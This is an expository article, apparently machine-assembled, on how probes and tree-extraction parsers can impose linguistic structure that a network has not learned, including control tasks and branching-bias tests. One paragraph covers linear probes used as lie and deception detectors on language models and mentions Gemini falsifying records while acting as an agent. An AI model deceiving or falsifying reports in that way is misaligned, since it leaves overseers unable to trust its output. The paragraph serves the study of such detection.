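# How interpretability tools can impose the linguistic structure they report

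## What a probe is, and where the analyst's theory enters

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Much of it concerns language models, which are networks that take in text and predict words. Software splits the text into tokens (whole words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The network passes these vectors through a series of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token, usually using information from the surrounding tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. The numbers in an activation aren't labeled with concepts like "verb" or "false", so researchers who want to know whether a network has learned grammar, or whether it distinguishes true statements from false ones, need a tool to relate the numbers to these concepts.

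The usual instrument is a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from activations. In 2015, Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained early examples to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, places the heyday of this work between 2016 and 2019, when it produced a large catalogue of information present in activations. The survey adds that researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information. One reason for care is that a probe can return only the kinds of answer its designer built into it, so a high score may owe as much to the designer's theory of language as to anything in the network.

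### Tagging one sentence

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, illustrate part-of-speech tagging with the sentence *Janet will back the bill*. Tagging gives each word a grammatical category, here proper noun, auxiliary, verb, determiner and noun. The hard word is *back*, which can take six different tags in English, depending on whether someone sits in the back, takes a back seat or backs a bill. A word type is an item in the vocabulary, and a word token is one occurrence of it in a sentence. In the Wall Street Journal text that Jurafsky and Martin count, 86% of word types take only one tag, but the ambiguous types are so common that they account for 55% of the tokens.

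Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained tagging probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They ran 39,832 training sentences through ELMo, kept its weights fixed, and took the first layer's activation $h$ for each word. (Where a model splits a word into pieces, a common choice is to take the activation of the first piece.) Their linear probe is

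$$y \sim \operatorname{softmax}(Ah + b).$$

The matrix $A$ has 45 rows, one for each tag in their tagset. To tag *back*, the probe multiplies each row by the activation, entry by entry, sums the products, and adds that tag's constant from $b$. This gives 45 scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that sum to one. Training starts from arbitrary values of $A$ and $b$ and gradually adjusts them to make the tags chosen by human annotators more probable. The researchers then measure accuracy on sentences outside the training set.

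A multilayer probe inserts an intermediate step:

$$y \sim \operatorname{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h)),$$

where $g$ replaces every negative number with zero. Hewitt and Liang's default version had 1,000 intermediate values. The extra step matters because a linear probe can only weigh the entries of $h$ and add them up. If a word were a verb exactly when two entries had opposite signs, no weighted sum of those entries could capture the rule, and a multilayer probe could.

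The two probes performed almost equally on this task, with 97.2% accuracy for the linear probe and 97.3% for the multilayer one. These scores are less impressive than they seem, since according to Jurafsky and Martin, humans score about 97%, and a method that ignores context and gives every word its most frequent tag in the training text scores about 92%.

Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2022) is the standard statement of the method and its limits. He writes the network as a function $f$ from an input $x$ to an output $y$, its activations at layer $l$ as $f_l(x)$, and the probe as a second function $g$ from $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$. The probe's accuracy depends on the probe, the network and the data each was trained on, but people tend to quote it as a fact about the network alone.

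### Trees, treebanks and scores

Tags describe words one at a time. To show how words fit together, linguists draw trees, mostly in one of two formats. One is the dependency tree, which links words directly. Each link runs from a head down to its dependent. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define it in *Dependency Parsing*, a single root has no incoming link, every other word has exactly one, and exactly one path leads from the root to each word. In *Janet will back the bill*, one common analysis makes *back* the root. *Janet* depends on it as subject, *will* as auxiliary and *bill* as object, and *the* depends on *bill*.

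A constituency tree groups words into nested phrases instead. In *Janet will back the bill*, the noun phrase *the bill* is part of the verb phrase *back the bill*, which is part of the larger verb phrase *will back the bill*. That phrase joins *Janet* to make the sentence, which is written in brackets as [Janet [will [back [the bill]]]].

A treebank is a corpus in which every sentence comes with such a tree. Annotators usually build one by running an automatic parser and correcting its output by hand (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*). The Penn Treebank, which supplied Hewitt and Liang's sentences, contains constituency trees. Universal Dependencies, a community project with nearly 200 treebanks in more than 100 languages, contains dependency trees whose relations come from a fixed list of 37.

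Scoring compares a predicted tree with the treebank's. For dependency trees, the unlabelled attachment score is the percentage of words that receive the right head, and the labelled attachment score also requires the right relation. If a probe wrongly attaches *the* to *back* but gets the other four words right, both scores are 80%. If it also calls *bill* an indirect object, the labelled score drops to 60% and the unlabelled score stays at 80%. Conventions vary, and Hewitt and Liang leave the root out of the count, which would lower the unlabelled score here to 75%.

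For constituency trees, the unit is the span, a stretch of words that forms a phrase. Precision is the share of predicted spans that appear in the treebank's tree, recall is the share of the treebank's spans that appear in the prediction, and F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. The example sentence has four spans longer than one word. The prediction [Janet [[will back] [the bill]]] also has four, and three of them match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 75%. The labelled version also requires the phrase's category to match.

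### Four places where an assumption enters

An analyst's assumptions get into a result through the labels, the permitted form of the answer, the capacity of the probe and the choice of sentences.

The labels come from a linguistic formalism, a system of rules and categories for describing sentences, and formalisms disagree even about ordinary cases. Jurafsky and Martin call the choice of head controversial for most phrases. In a verb phrase, the rules they reproduce from Collins (1999) for finding heads in Penn Treebank trees choose a modal verb such as *will* over a base-form verb such as *back*, whereas Universal Dependencies treats the base-form verb as the head.

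| Word | Universal Dependencies tag | Penn Treebank tag | Head in Universal Dependencies | Head under Collins's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janet | PROPN | NNP | back | will |
| will | AUX | MD | back | (root) |
| back | VERB | VB | (root) | will |
| the | DET | DT | bill | bill |
| bill | NOUN | NN | back | back |

Both analyses are defensible, but they agree on only two of the five heads, so a probe that reproduced one perfectly would score 40% against the other. Categories raise the same problem. Korean words that translate English adjectives behave as a subclass of verbs, so a probe with an adjective label imposes a distinction that Korean grammar draws differently. Belinkov counts this among the method's built-in limits, because someone has to name the property in advance, usually from whatever annotated data exists, and that data is often English. He mentions one attempt to avoid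 this, by Michael, Botha and Tenney, whose probe learned its own clusters. Some clusters matched familiar categories such as personhood, and others matched nothing that common datasets annotate.

Restricting the form of a tool's answer can settle a question before anyone looks at the network. Belinkov describes a family of methods that score every pair of words, for instance by the distance between their activations, and feed the scores to a parsing algorithm that finds the highest-scoring tree. Even if the scores are random, the algorithm returns a tree, which for five words is one of 625 possible rooted trees. The tool would therefore report that the sentence has a tree whatever the network had learned. Only the particular tree can count as evidence, and only insofar as it fits the treebank better than an uninformed tree would. Hewitt and Liang's dependency probe doesn't require a tree.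 It picks a head for each word separately, so its links may form a loop. The reference answers can also have a form imposed on them. The most widely used English dependency treebanks were converted automatically from constituency trees, and the conversion never produces crossing links. That makes them wrong for *JetBlue canceled our flight this morning which was already late*, where the link from *flight* to *late* has to cross another.

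A probe's capacity is how much it can compute on its own. A probe that only identified which word each activation belongs to, then looked up that word's most common tag, would score around 92%, but all it would have found in the network is the identity of the input. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe can recover the input token from the earliest layers with high accuracy. Hewitt and Liang point out more generally that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input, which is why they designed control tasks with random labels.

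The usual remedy is to keep the probe linear, but this assumes that the network stores the property in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. Conneau and colleagues favoured multilayer probes because useful properties might not be stored that way. Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues went further and argued for the most complex probe available. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount that knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property, and on that view a weak probe gives an underestimate. The disagreement is about what to measure. Restricting the probe helps show which information is easy to extract from an activation, but it misses some of the total information there.

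The choice of sentences also affects what a probe appears to find. If every sentence in a probing dataset looked like *Janet will back the bill*, a probe for grammatical subjects could score perfectly by picking the first word. The problem would show only on a sentence such as *Yesterday Janet backed the bill*. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what a science of AI would require, cites a less obvious, real case from work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, a language model from 2018. Single neurons and directions in BERT's activation space appeared to encode simple concepts, partly because the researchers inspected a narrow range of sentences. Belinkov notes that few researchers have studied how the size and composition of the probing dataset affect results.

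### Three claims that accuracy seems to support

Suppose a probe correctly tags *back* as a verb and is about as accurate on everything else it tags. Reports of such a result tend to conflate three claims: that the property can be predicted from the activations, that the network computed it, and that the network uses it.

Accuracy on new sentences supports the claim about prediction, provided the sentences are varied enough. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical treatment, states that a successful probe shows that the activations carry correlational information about the property, and that if every probe anyone tries fails, this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent. Sometimes it is enough to show that the information is present. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a speech model that may store the speaker's identity.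 For privacy, it matters that someone could extract the identity, however little the rest of the model's processing relies on it.

Saying that the network computed the property is a stronger claim, because the information may already have been in the input. *The* is always a determiner, so a probe can tag it correctly even if the network has done no grammatical analysis. Ambiguous words are a better test, but still an imperfect one. The activation for *back* may contain a trace of the preceding *will*, and a probe can learn from the treebank that words after *will* tend to be verbs. The network would then have supplied only the two neighbouring words, and the grammar would have come from the probe. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes extracted a significant amount of information even from networks with randomised weights. *Conditional probing* (2021) offers a way to subtract what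 the input already provides. The analyst trains one probe on a baseline, such as the word's own vector, and another on the baseline together with the layer of interest, then credits the layer only with the improvement.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't establish that the network uses the property. Researchers train the probe after the network, on a different task, and the network's output plays no part in the probe's score. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the models' task. They found that probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. To show that a network uses a property, researchers have to intervene by changing the activations during a computation and checking whether the output changes.

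These distinctions matter for AI safety because claims that a model believes or hides something increasingly rest on the same kind of probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) writes its baseline deception detector as $P(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between zero and one. This is the linear tagging probe with two labels instead of 45. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier probes for truth, lying and deception; all were linear, and they differed mainly in their training data. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) applies such probes to Chinese models that censor their answers. The analyst still has to decide what counts as a lie and which examples represent it, and inferring a belief from a probe's predictions requires at least as much justification as inferring grammar from them. In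 *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe distinguished records in which Google's Gemini had falsified something while working as an agent. The probe may be useful for auditing behaviour, but its success is not evidence about what happened inside Gemini, because the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed those records.

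## Parsing algorithms that favour the trees they are scored against

A parser that has to return a tree can also favour one kind of tree over another. From 2017 to 2019, a series of papers relied on a parser that was biased towards English-looking trees even without any information from a network. This is the clearest case of structure by construction, meaning structure that a tool would report whatever the network had learned, because anyone can work out the bias by hand.

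The papers tried to extract phrase structure from language models trained only on plain text. In *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon*, Shen, Lin and colleagues (2017) built a model that computes a number for each word that determines how far back the model looks when predicting the next word. A high number should mark the start of a large phrase, so splitting the sentence at its high numbers should give a tree. On Wall Street Journal sentences of up to ten words, these trees reached an F1 of 70.0, compared with 34.7 for random trees, and they concluded that the model "can discover the underlying syntactic structure". In the same table, right-branching trees, in which every phrase is one word followed by the rest, scored 61.7 without needing a network.

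Shen, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Neurons*, moved the idea to the LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and carries a memory vector forward. At each word, a "forget gate" sets how much of each memory entry survives. Their version, the ON-LSTM, ranks the entries, so that it can erase a high-ranking one only by erasing everything below it. Information about long phrases should then settle near the top, and a large erasure should mean that a large phrase has just ended. The score for word $t$ is the amount erased,

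$$\hat d_t = D - \sum_{k=1}^{D} \tilde f_{t,k},$$

where $D$ is the number of gate values and $\tilde f_{t,k}$ is the fraction that gate $k$ keeps. The best layer averaged an F1 of 47.7 on the full test section of the Penn Treebank, a record at the time.

### The splitting rules

*A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019) lists five papers that relied on the same parser, including *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models* (2018), a replication of the first model. It restates the parser as a short set of rules, under which the parser takes a stretch of words and finds the one with the highest score.

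1. If the stretch has only two words, separate them.
2. If the highest-scoring word comes first, split it off from the rest.
3. If it comes last, split it off from the rest.
4. If it is somewhere in the middle, split just before it, so that it becomes the first word of the right-hand part.

Then do the same to each part until only single words remain.

The bias comes from rule 4, which has to put the highest-scoring word on one side of the cut. In *dogs chase cats*, if *dogs* has the highest score, rule 2 gives [dogs [chase cats]]. If *chase* has the highest score, rule 4 gives the same tree. The parser gives the left-branching [[dogs chase] cats] only if *cats* has the highest score. With random scores, each word is equally likely to score highest, so the parser returns the right-branching tree two times in three. A mirror-image version of rule 4, which cuts just after the highest-scoring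 word, reverses these odds.

The right-branching tree is also the correct one, as it often is in English, where verbs come before their objects and prepositions before their nouns. *Janet will back the bill* branches right at every level: [Janet [will [back [the bill]]]]. Of the 120 ways to rank five words by score, 26 produce this tree and only two produce the fully left-branching tree, [[[[Janet will] back] the] bill]. If all 14 binary trees for five words were equally likely, each would come from eight or nine of the 120 rankings.

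### Trees that no scores can produce

One of those 14 trees never turns up. Dyer and colleagues illustrate it with *some trees grow branches leftwards*, bracketed as [[some trees] [[grow branches] leftwards]]. To cut between *trees* and *grow*, the parser needs *grow* to have the highest score in the sentence. But *grow* then still has the highest score in *grow branches leftwards*, so rule 2 splits it off by itself, and the phrase *grow branches* can't form. In general the parser can't produce any tree whose brackets contain a closing bracket followed directly by two opening ones. (These are brackets around phrases, with none around single words.)

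Let $a_n$ be the number of trees within the parser's reach for a sentence of $n$ words. Then $a_1 = a_2 = 1$, and for longer sentences

$$a_n = 2a_{n-1} + \sum_{k=3}^{n-1} a_{k-1}\,a_{n-k}.$$

The first term covers trees that start by splitting off the first or last word. Each term in the sum covers a cut before word $k$, which leaves $k-1$ words on the left, word $k$ by itself, and $n-k$ words after it. Dyer and colleagues mistakenly print the sum as starting at $k=2$, which counts some trees twice and would give three trees for a three-word sentence, which has two. The parser reaches 13 of 14 trees for five words, 275 of 429 for eight, 2,327 of 4,862 for ten, and about a tenth of the trees for twenty.

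The parser can still earn partial credit on a sentence whose correct tree it cannot produce, because F1 counts matching spans. In the sentence about trees, for example, it can get *some trees* and *grow branches leftwards* right. Dyer and colleagues suspected that on English, the parser gains more from favouring right-branching trees than it loses from being unable to produce some trees. To check, they simulated random trees and scored them against the treebank's test section. The parser's trees had an expected F1 of 19.9 when it was given random scores, compared with 18.3 when all binary trees were equally likely and 16.8 for the mirror-image parser.

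### How much the parser contributed

A point and a half of F1 is a modest advantage, but the effect looks much larger with scores from a trained model. Dyer and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer LSTM and used the sum of its forget-gate values at each word as the score. With the original parser, it reached an F1 of 47.0, almost the same as the ON-LSTM's 47.7, so the specialised architecture had added very little on this test. With the mirror-image parser, the same LSTM fell to 33.8.

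Reversing rule 4 also moves the cut, which makes the 13.2-point drop easy to overinterpret. If an LSTM discards the most information when it reads the first word of a new phrase, the boundary belongs before that word, and the mirror-image parser puts it one word too late. With random scores, which have no boundaries to misplace, the two versions differ by only 3.1 points. The 13.2-point drop therefore combines the effects of preferring one kind of tree and misreading the signal, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

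Du, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Better Language Modeling*, converted the scores of an ON-LSTM into trees twice, once with the original, biased parser and once with an unbiased one that treats each score as belonging to the gap between two words. F1 fell from 44.2 with the biased parser to 39.0 with the unbiased one. They also measured the ratio of words that were left children in the tree to words that were right children, which rises as trees branch to the right. Almost all of the resemblance to English on this measure came from the parser. The ratio was 2.22 in the treebank, 2.09 in the trees from the biased parser and 1.08 in those from the unbiased parser.

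| Trees | F1 on the Penn Treebank test section | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Always left-branching | 9.0 | Shen and colleagues |
| Random scores, mirror-image parser | 16.8 | Dyer and colleagues |
| All binary trees equally likely | 18.3 | Dyer and colleagues |
| Random scores, original parser | 19.9 | Dyer and colleagues |
| LSTM, mirror-image parser | 33.8 | Dyer and colleagues |
| ON-LSTM, unbiased parser | 39.0 | Du and colleagues |
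| Always right-branching | 39.8 | Shen and colleagues |
| ON-LSTM, original parser | 44.2 | Du and colleagues |
| LSTM, original parser | 47.0 | Dyer and colleagues |

The parser's bias explains only part of the results in the table. Even when that bias lowered its score, the LSTM scored twice as high as random trees, so its forget gates do carry information about where phrases begin. How impressive the scores are depends on the baseline. Both 39.0 and 33.8 are far above random, but 39.0 is slightly below the score from always branching right without looking at the words, and 33.8 is well below it.

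In *Latent Tree Learning with Ordered Neurons*, Zhang (2020) trained the ON-LSTM five times from different random starting points and compared the resulting trees. They agreed with an F1 of 65.7, whereas random trees agreed at 24.8. A parser's bias alone would not produce that much agreement, so the five networks must have learned something in common. Part of it was a habit of cutting just before verbs. In a sample of 30 subordinate clauses, such as *before prices stabilize*, the networks put the highest cut right before the verb between 67% and 90% of the time. The treebank's trees never do this, because they keep the clause together and cut at its edge. The habit still scores well on verb phrases, which nearly always start with a verb. The networks found 55.5% of verb phrases, compared with 12.5% for random trees, but only 20.8% of subordinate clauses, so the regularity they learned is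 some way short of a grammar.

### Scoring gaps instead of words

The fault in the parser is that the highest-scoring word remains in one of the two parts after a cut. It still has the highest score there, so it determines the next cut in that part. Dyer and colleagues proposed two repairs. One is to score the gaps between words. Once the parser has cut at a gap, that gap lies outside both parts and can't affect later cuts. A three-word sentence has two gaps, each equally likely to have the higher random score, so the bias disappears and the parser can group *grow branches* together. The other repair is to score every possible span, which requires many more scores. Parsers trained on treebanks already used both methods. Dyer and colleagues thought the difficulty was finding a quantity in an ordinary language model that could plausibly be read as the score of a gap.

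Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, measured how far apart neighbouring words were in a network's activations, or in its attention, the weights that determine how much each word draws on the others. They then cut the sentence at the largest distances. The method needs no special architecture, and they applied it to two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet. The eight networks scored between 32.4 and 40.1. Right-branching trees scored 39.4 in the same evaluation, and only one network scored higher, while one scored the same. Even these scores depend partly on the treebank, because the researchers chose the layer and distance measure that worked best for each network on annotated sentences.

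They then put the bias back in on purpose. For a sentence with $m$ gaps and an average distance of $\bar d$, they replaced each distance $d_i$ with

$$\hat d_i = d_i + \lambda\,\bar d\left(1-\frac{i-1}{m-1}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 1.5$, the first gap gains one and a half times the average distance and the last gap gains nothing, so the parser tends to split sentences early and build right-branching trees. Every network's score rose, by 2.9 to 10.2 points, with most of the improvement on verb phrases and subordinate clauses. The added term contains no information about the words, yet it made more difference to BERT's score than any reasonable choice among the four types of network.

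A term that favours one branching direction is fine if the aim is to parse English, as Dyer and colleagues say of their own case. They also allow that such a preference could belong in a theory of how children learn language, provided the theory explains how a child learns which direction to prefer. It becomes a problem when a paper presents the resulting score as a measure of what a network learned from text. Kim and colleagues' version at least lets a reader see how much the term contributes, by setting $\lambda$ to zero.

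Gap scores can also understate what a network has learned. *The Limitations of Limited Context for Constituency Parsing* (Li and Risteski, 2021) compares *I drink coffee with milk* and *I drink coffee with friends*. In the first, *coffee with milk* is a phrase, while in the second, *with friends* describes the drinking. The trees differ in the middle of the sentence, but the words differ only at the end, so a network that reads from left to right has to score the earlier gaps before it reads the word that distinguishes them. The paper proves that if every score can depend on the whole sentence, gap scores can represent the most probable tree under any probabilistic context-free grammar (a set of phrase-building rules with probabilities). If each score can depend only on words up to a limited distance ahead, there are grammars for which the chance of getting that tree is arbitrarily small.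 The paper's example is a grammar with $m$ sentences that are identical up to the last word, which determines how an early phrase divides. A parser whose scores are fixed before that word has to guess, and is right one time in $m$. The original models have this restriction. A low parsing score for a left-to-right network may therefore mean only that the researcher read the gap scores too early.

### Finding which part of the method is biased

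A tree extracted from a network depends on the network, on the quantity the researcher chose to read from it, and on the parser. In *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested each of these for bias by reversing the word order of an entire English corpus. This turns a right-branching language into a left-branching one and changes nothing else. A method's "branching gap" is its F1 on English minus its F1 on reversed English, and it should be near zero if the method is unbiased.

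They first tested the parsers on random scores, so that no network was involved. The parser with rule 4 had a gap of +3.22. This is close to the 3.1 points between Dyer and colleagues' two versions, as expected, because reversing the sentence has the same effect as reversing the rule. The gap was only +0.03 for Kim and colleagues' gap-based parser, but +10.70 for a parser from Wu and colleagues (2020). On random scores alone, Wu and colleagues' parser reached 26.1 on English, eight points above random trees. With scores from BERT it reached 35.82, the same as always branching right, but on reversed English it dropped to 19.52.

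To test whether the quantity read from the network was itself biased, Li and colleagues kept the unbiased parser and replaced the learned values with random ones. Distances between random activations showed no bias, but distances between random attention patterns produced a gap of +7.27 when each word could attend only to itself and the words before it, as in GPT-2. They suggest that attention spreads more thinly as the sentence goes on, so neighbouring words differ most near the beginning and the parser splits the sentence there first. These biases don't simply add up, since Kim and colleagues' full method, applied to a trained GPT-2, scored 5.20 points higher on reversed English than on English.

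Li and colleagues then tested the language models for bias. They trained each model twice, once on English and once on reversed English, and extracted trees with the method that had shown no bias, which combined distances between activations with the gap-based parser.

| Source of the scores | F1 on English | F1 on reversed English | Branching gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 24.93 | 25.23 | −0.30 |
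| GPT-2 | 23.85 | 26.09 | −2.24 |
| LSTM | 28.72 | 26.22 | +2.50 |
| Random | 18.31 | 18.37 | −0.06 |

BERT, which reads in both directions, shows almost no preference. The gaps for GPT-2 and the LSTM point in opposite directions and may not mean much, since retraining GPT-2 from a different random start could shift its score by about 1.5 points. Little structure remains once the method is fair. The networks score between 5 and 11 points above random trees in either direction, and on English they all score below the 35.82 that comes from always branching right. Li and colleagues trained on a small corpus to keep the cost down, so larger models might do better.

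This work provides two checks for any tool that extracts trees: running it on random scores, and running it on a language or corpus that branches the other way. Both are worth doing. A parser from Mareček and Rosa (2018) had a branching gap of almost zero, but on random scores it beat random trees by three points on both English and reversed English. Li and colleagues suspect that it favours balanced trees, a bias that reversing the corpus can't reveal. For the second check, a natural language can replace a reversed one. Trees in the German treebank that Li and colleagues used lean to the left, and Wu and colleagues' parser scored 8.95 there on random scores, about half the score of random trees.

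The random-score check also works for discourse structure, not just grammar. In *Neural Generative Rhetorical Structure Parsing*, Mabona, Rimell and colleagues (2019) built a parser that produces trees showing how the clauses of a document relate to one another. Its trees kept branching left, although documents mostly branch right. When they replaced the trained model with one that rated every option equally, the trees still branched left, more strongly the longer the document. The search procedure caused this bias because it keeps only a limited number of partial trees at each step. Most of the joining in a right-branching tree happens late, and by then the limited places were often already filled. A new search procedure without this flaw, applied to the same trained model, raised accuracy on unlabelled structure from 60.8 to 67.6.

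## Tests that give the probe random labels

Feeding random scores to a parser shows how much of the resulting tree comes from the parser. A probe needs a different test because it learns whatever it contributes from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang therefore designed a control task, which keeps the network and the sentences but replaces the real labels with random ones that no language model could have learned from text. If a probe predicts the random labels about as well as it predicts parts of speech, its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence that the network has sorted words into grammatical categories.

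### One random label per word type

A fresh random label for every word token would tell a researcher little. Nothing in the training sentences would help with the test sentences, so even the most flexible probe would score at chance. Hewitt and Liang instead draw one label for each word type and give it to every token of that type, whatever the context. If $C(v)$ is the label drawn for word type $v$, the correct answers for a sentence are

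$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1,\dots,x_T) = (C(x_1),\dots,C(x_T)).$$

To score well on the control task, a probe has to identify which word an activation belongs to and recall that word's random label. For tagging, Hewitt and Liang draw these labels from the 45 real tags in proportion to their frequency in text, so a common tag in the real task is about as common in the control task.

Descriptions of control tasks can easily omit the condition that the label stays fixed. Barez and colleagues, for example, define a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (2026) probe networks that forecast time series and include a random-label task on which no probe exceeds 26.4%, where chance is 25%. They use the task as a sanity check on their software, which is reasonable, but it doesn't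 test for memorising, because even a probe that could memorise everything would score at chance on labels that never repeat.

The dependency version has to work for sentences of any length, so a random label can't be a fixed position such as "word 4". Hewitt and Liang give each word type one of three rules, with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. For *Janet will back the bill*, the draws might come out like this:

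| Word | Real tag | Control tag | Real head | Control rule | Control head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janet | proper noun | verb | back | last word | bill |
| will | auxiliary | noun | back | itself | will |
| back | verb | determiner | (root) | first word | Janet |
| the | determiner | verb | bill | first word | Janet |
| bill | noun | auxiliary | back | itself | bill |

Suppose a probe is trained on this sentence and tested on *the bill will come back*. *Back* is now an adverb, so a probe for real tags has to detect the change from the activation. In the control task, *back* is still a determiner and still attaches to the first word, which is now *the*. The probe can reliably label at most four of the five words. It can get *come* right only by chance, because that word type never occurred in training and its label is unrelated to any other word's. In general, the ceiling on a control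 task is the share of test tokens whose types appeared in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

### Selectivity on ELMo

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo's first layer. To predict tags, they compared a linear probe with probes that had one or two hidden layers (sets of intermediate values). Their simplest probe for predicting heads was bilinear, meaning that it scores word $j$ as a possible head of word $i$ by computing $h_j^\top A h_i$, with one learned matrix $A$ for all pairs.

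| Probe | Tags | Control tags | Selectivity | Heads | Control heads | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Default settings** | | | | | | |
| Linear (tags), bilinear (heads) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| **With dropout** | | | | | | |
| Linear (tags), bilinear (heads) | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
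| One hidden layer | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| **Settings chosen for selectivity** | | | | | | |
| Linear (tags), bilinear (heads) | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The probe with one hidden layer beats the linear probe by only a tenth of a point on real tags but by more than 20 points on random ones. A probe that can memorise random labels for 93% of tokens could also have memorised the usual tag of most words, so its extra tenth of a point may not come from ELMo at all. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the random tags right, so it too can memorise many labels.

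The selectivities for heads are much lower than those for tags, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the control task for heads has only three rules. A probe that ignores the words and always applies one of those rules is right about a third of the time. In their discussion, Hewitt and Liang give the selectivities without regularisation as 16.7 for the bilinear probe and 1.3 for the probe with two hidden layers, but in their table those figures come from the runs with dropout. The figures without regularisation are 6.6 and 1.9, a much smaller gap.

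Dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero at each training step, was the most popular way to regularise probes, or restrain them during training, but it did almost nothing to improve the selectivity of multilayer probes. Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better. Cutting it from 1,000 values to 10 lowered the accuracy of the tagging probe with one hidden layer by 12 points on random tags and a tenth of a point on real ones. Training on fewer sentences also helped with tags, because the probe needs fewer examples to learn real tags than random ones, but it lowered accuracy on heads. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, was the most useful method for heads. Stopping training early made little difference for tags but improved the selectivity of the multilayer probes for heads.

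Hewitt and Liang picked the final settings by hand and didn't always choose the most selective ones. Their chosen bilinear probe has a selectivity of 7.9, while one with dropout has a selectivity of 16.7 and is only 0.6 points less accurate.

The probes also made different mistakes. The multilayer probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in *rental equipment*, but it often tagged singular proper nouns as plural if they ended in *-s*, like *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.* Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected signs of plurality and signs of a proper noun separately and then combined them itself. If so, the probe had learned a rule. A control task can't detect that, because its random labels contain no rules and test only how well a probe memorises individual words. A probe could therefore have high selectivity and still supply grammatical rules, like the one about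 words that follow *will*.

### Why the ranking of ELMo's layers changes

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and some readers concluded that the first layer represents them better. But the second layer has higher selectivity. The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results for the linear probe, with control accuracy calculated by subtraction. The first row is for an untrained network that reads ELMo's trained word vectors.

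| Source of the activations | Tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Accuracy on real tags falls by 0.6 points from the first layer to the second, while accuracy on random tags falls by 6 points. Hewitt and Liang argue that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on something else, presumably a representation of the part of speech. They make the same argument about the untrained network, which almost matches the second layer on real tags but makes word identity much easier to read.

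This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make the second layer the better representation of parts of speech. If every activation had extra entries identifying its word, tag information would be exactly as accessible as before, but control accuracy would rise and selectivity would fall. A layer can therefore gain selectivity just by losing information about word identity. Hewitt and Liang also describe the second layer as more selective for every probe, but in their own results the bilinear probe's selectivity for heads falls from 6.7 to 6.2.

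A more recent experiment shows that word identity can strongly distort selectivity. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed two sizes of the language model Pythia at 19 points during training. Selectivity was negative at every point for two properties, the length of a word's dependency link and its depth in the tree. Both properties depend mostly on the rest of the sentence, so they are hard to read from one activation, while the word itself is easy to read. Selectivity still rose steadily during training as the probes got better at the real task, so a negative value doesn't show that a network lacks a property.

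### The objection from information theory

Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to ask whether a successful probe shows that the network encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject this question as a false dichotomy in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*.

Let $T$ be a word's tag and $R$ its activation. The mutual information that they want a probe to estimate is

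$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R),$$

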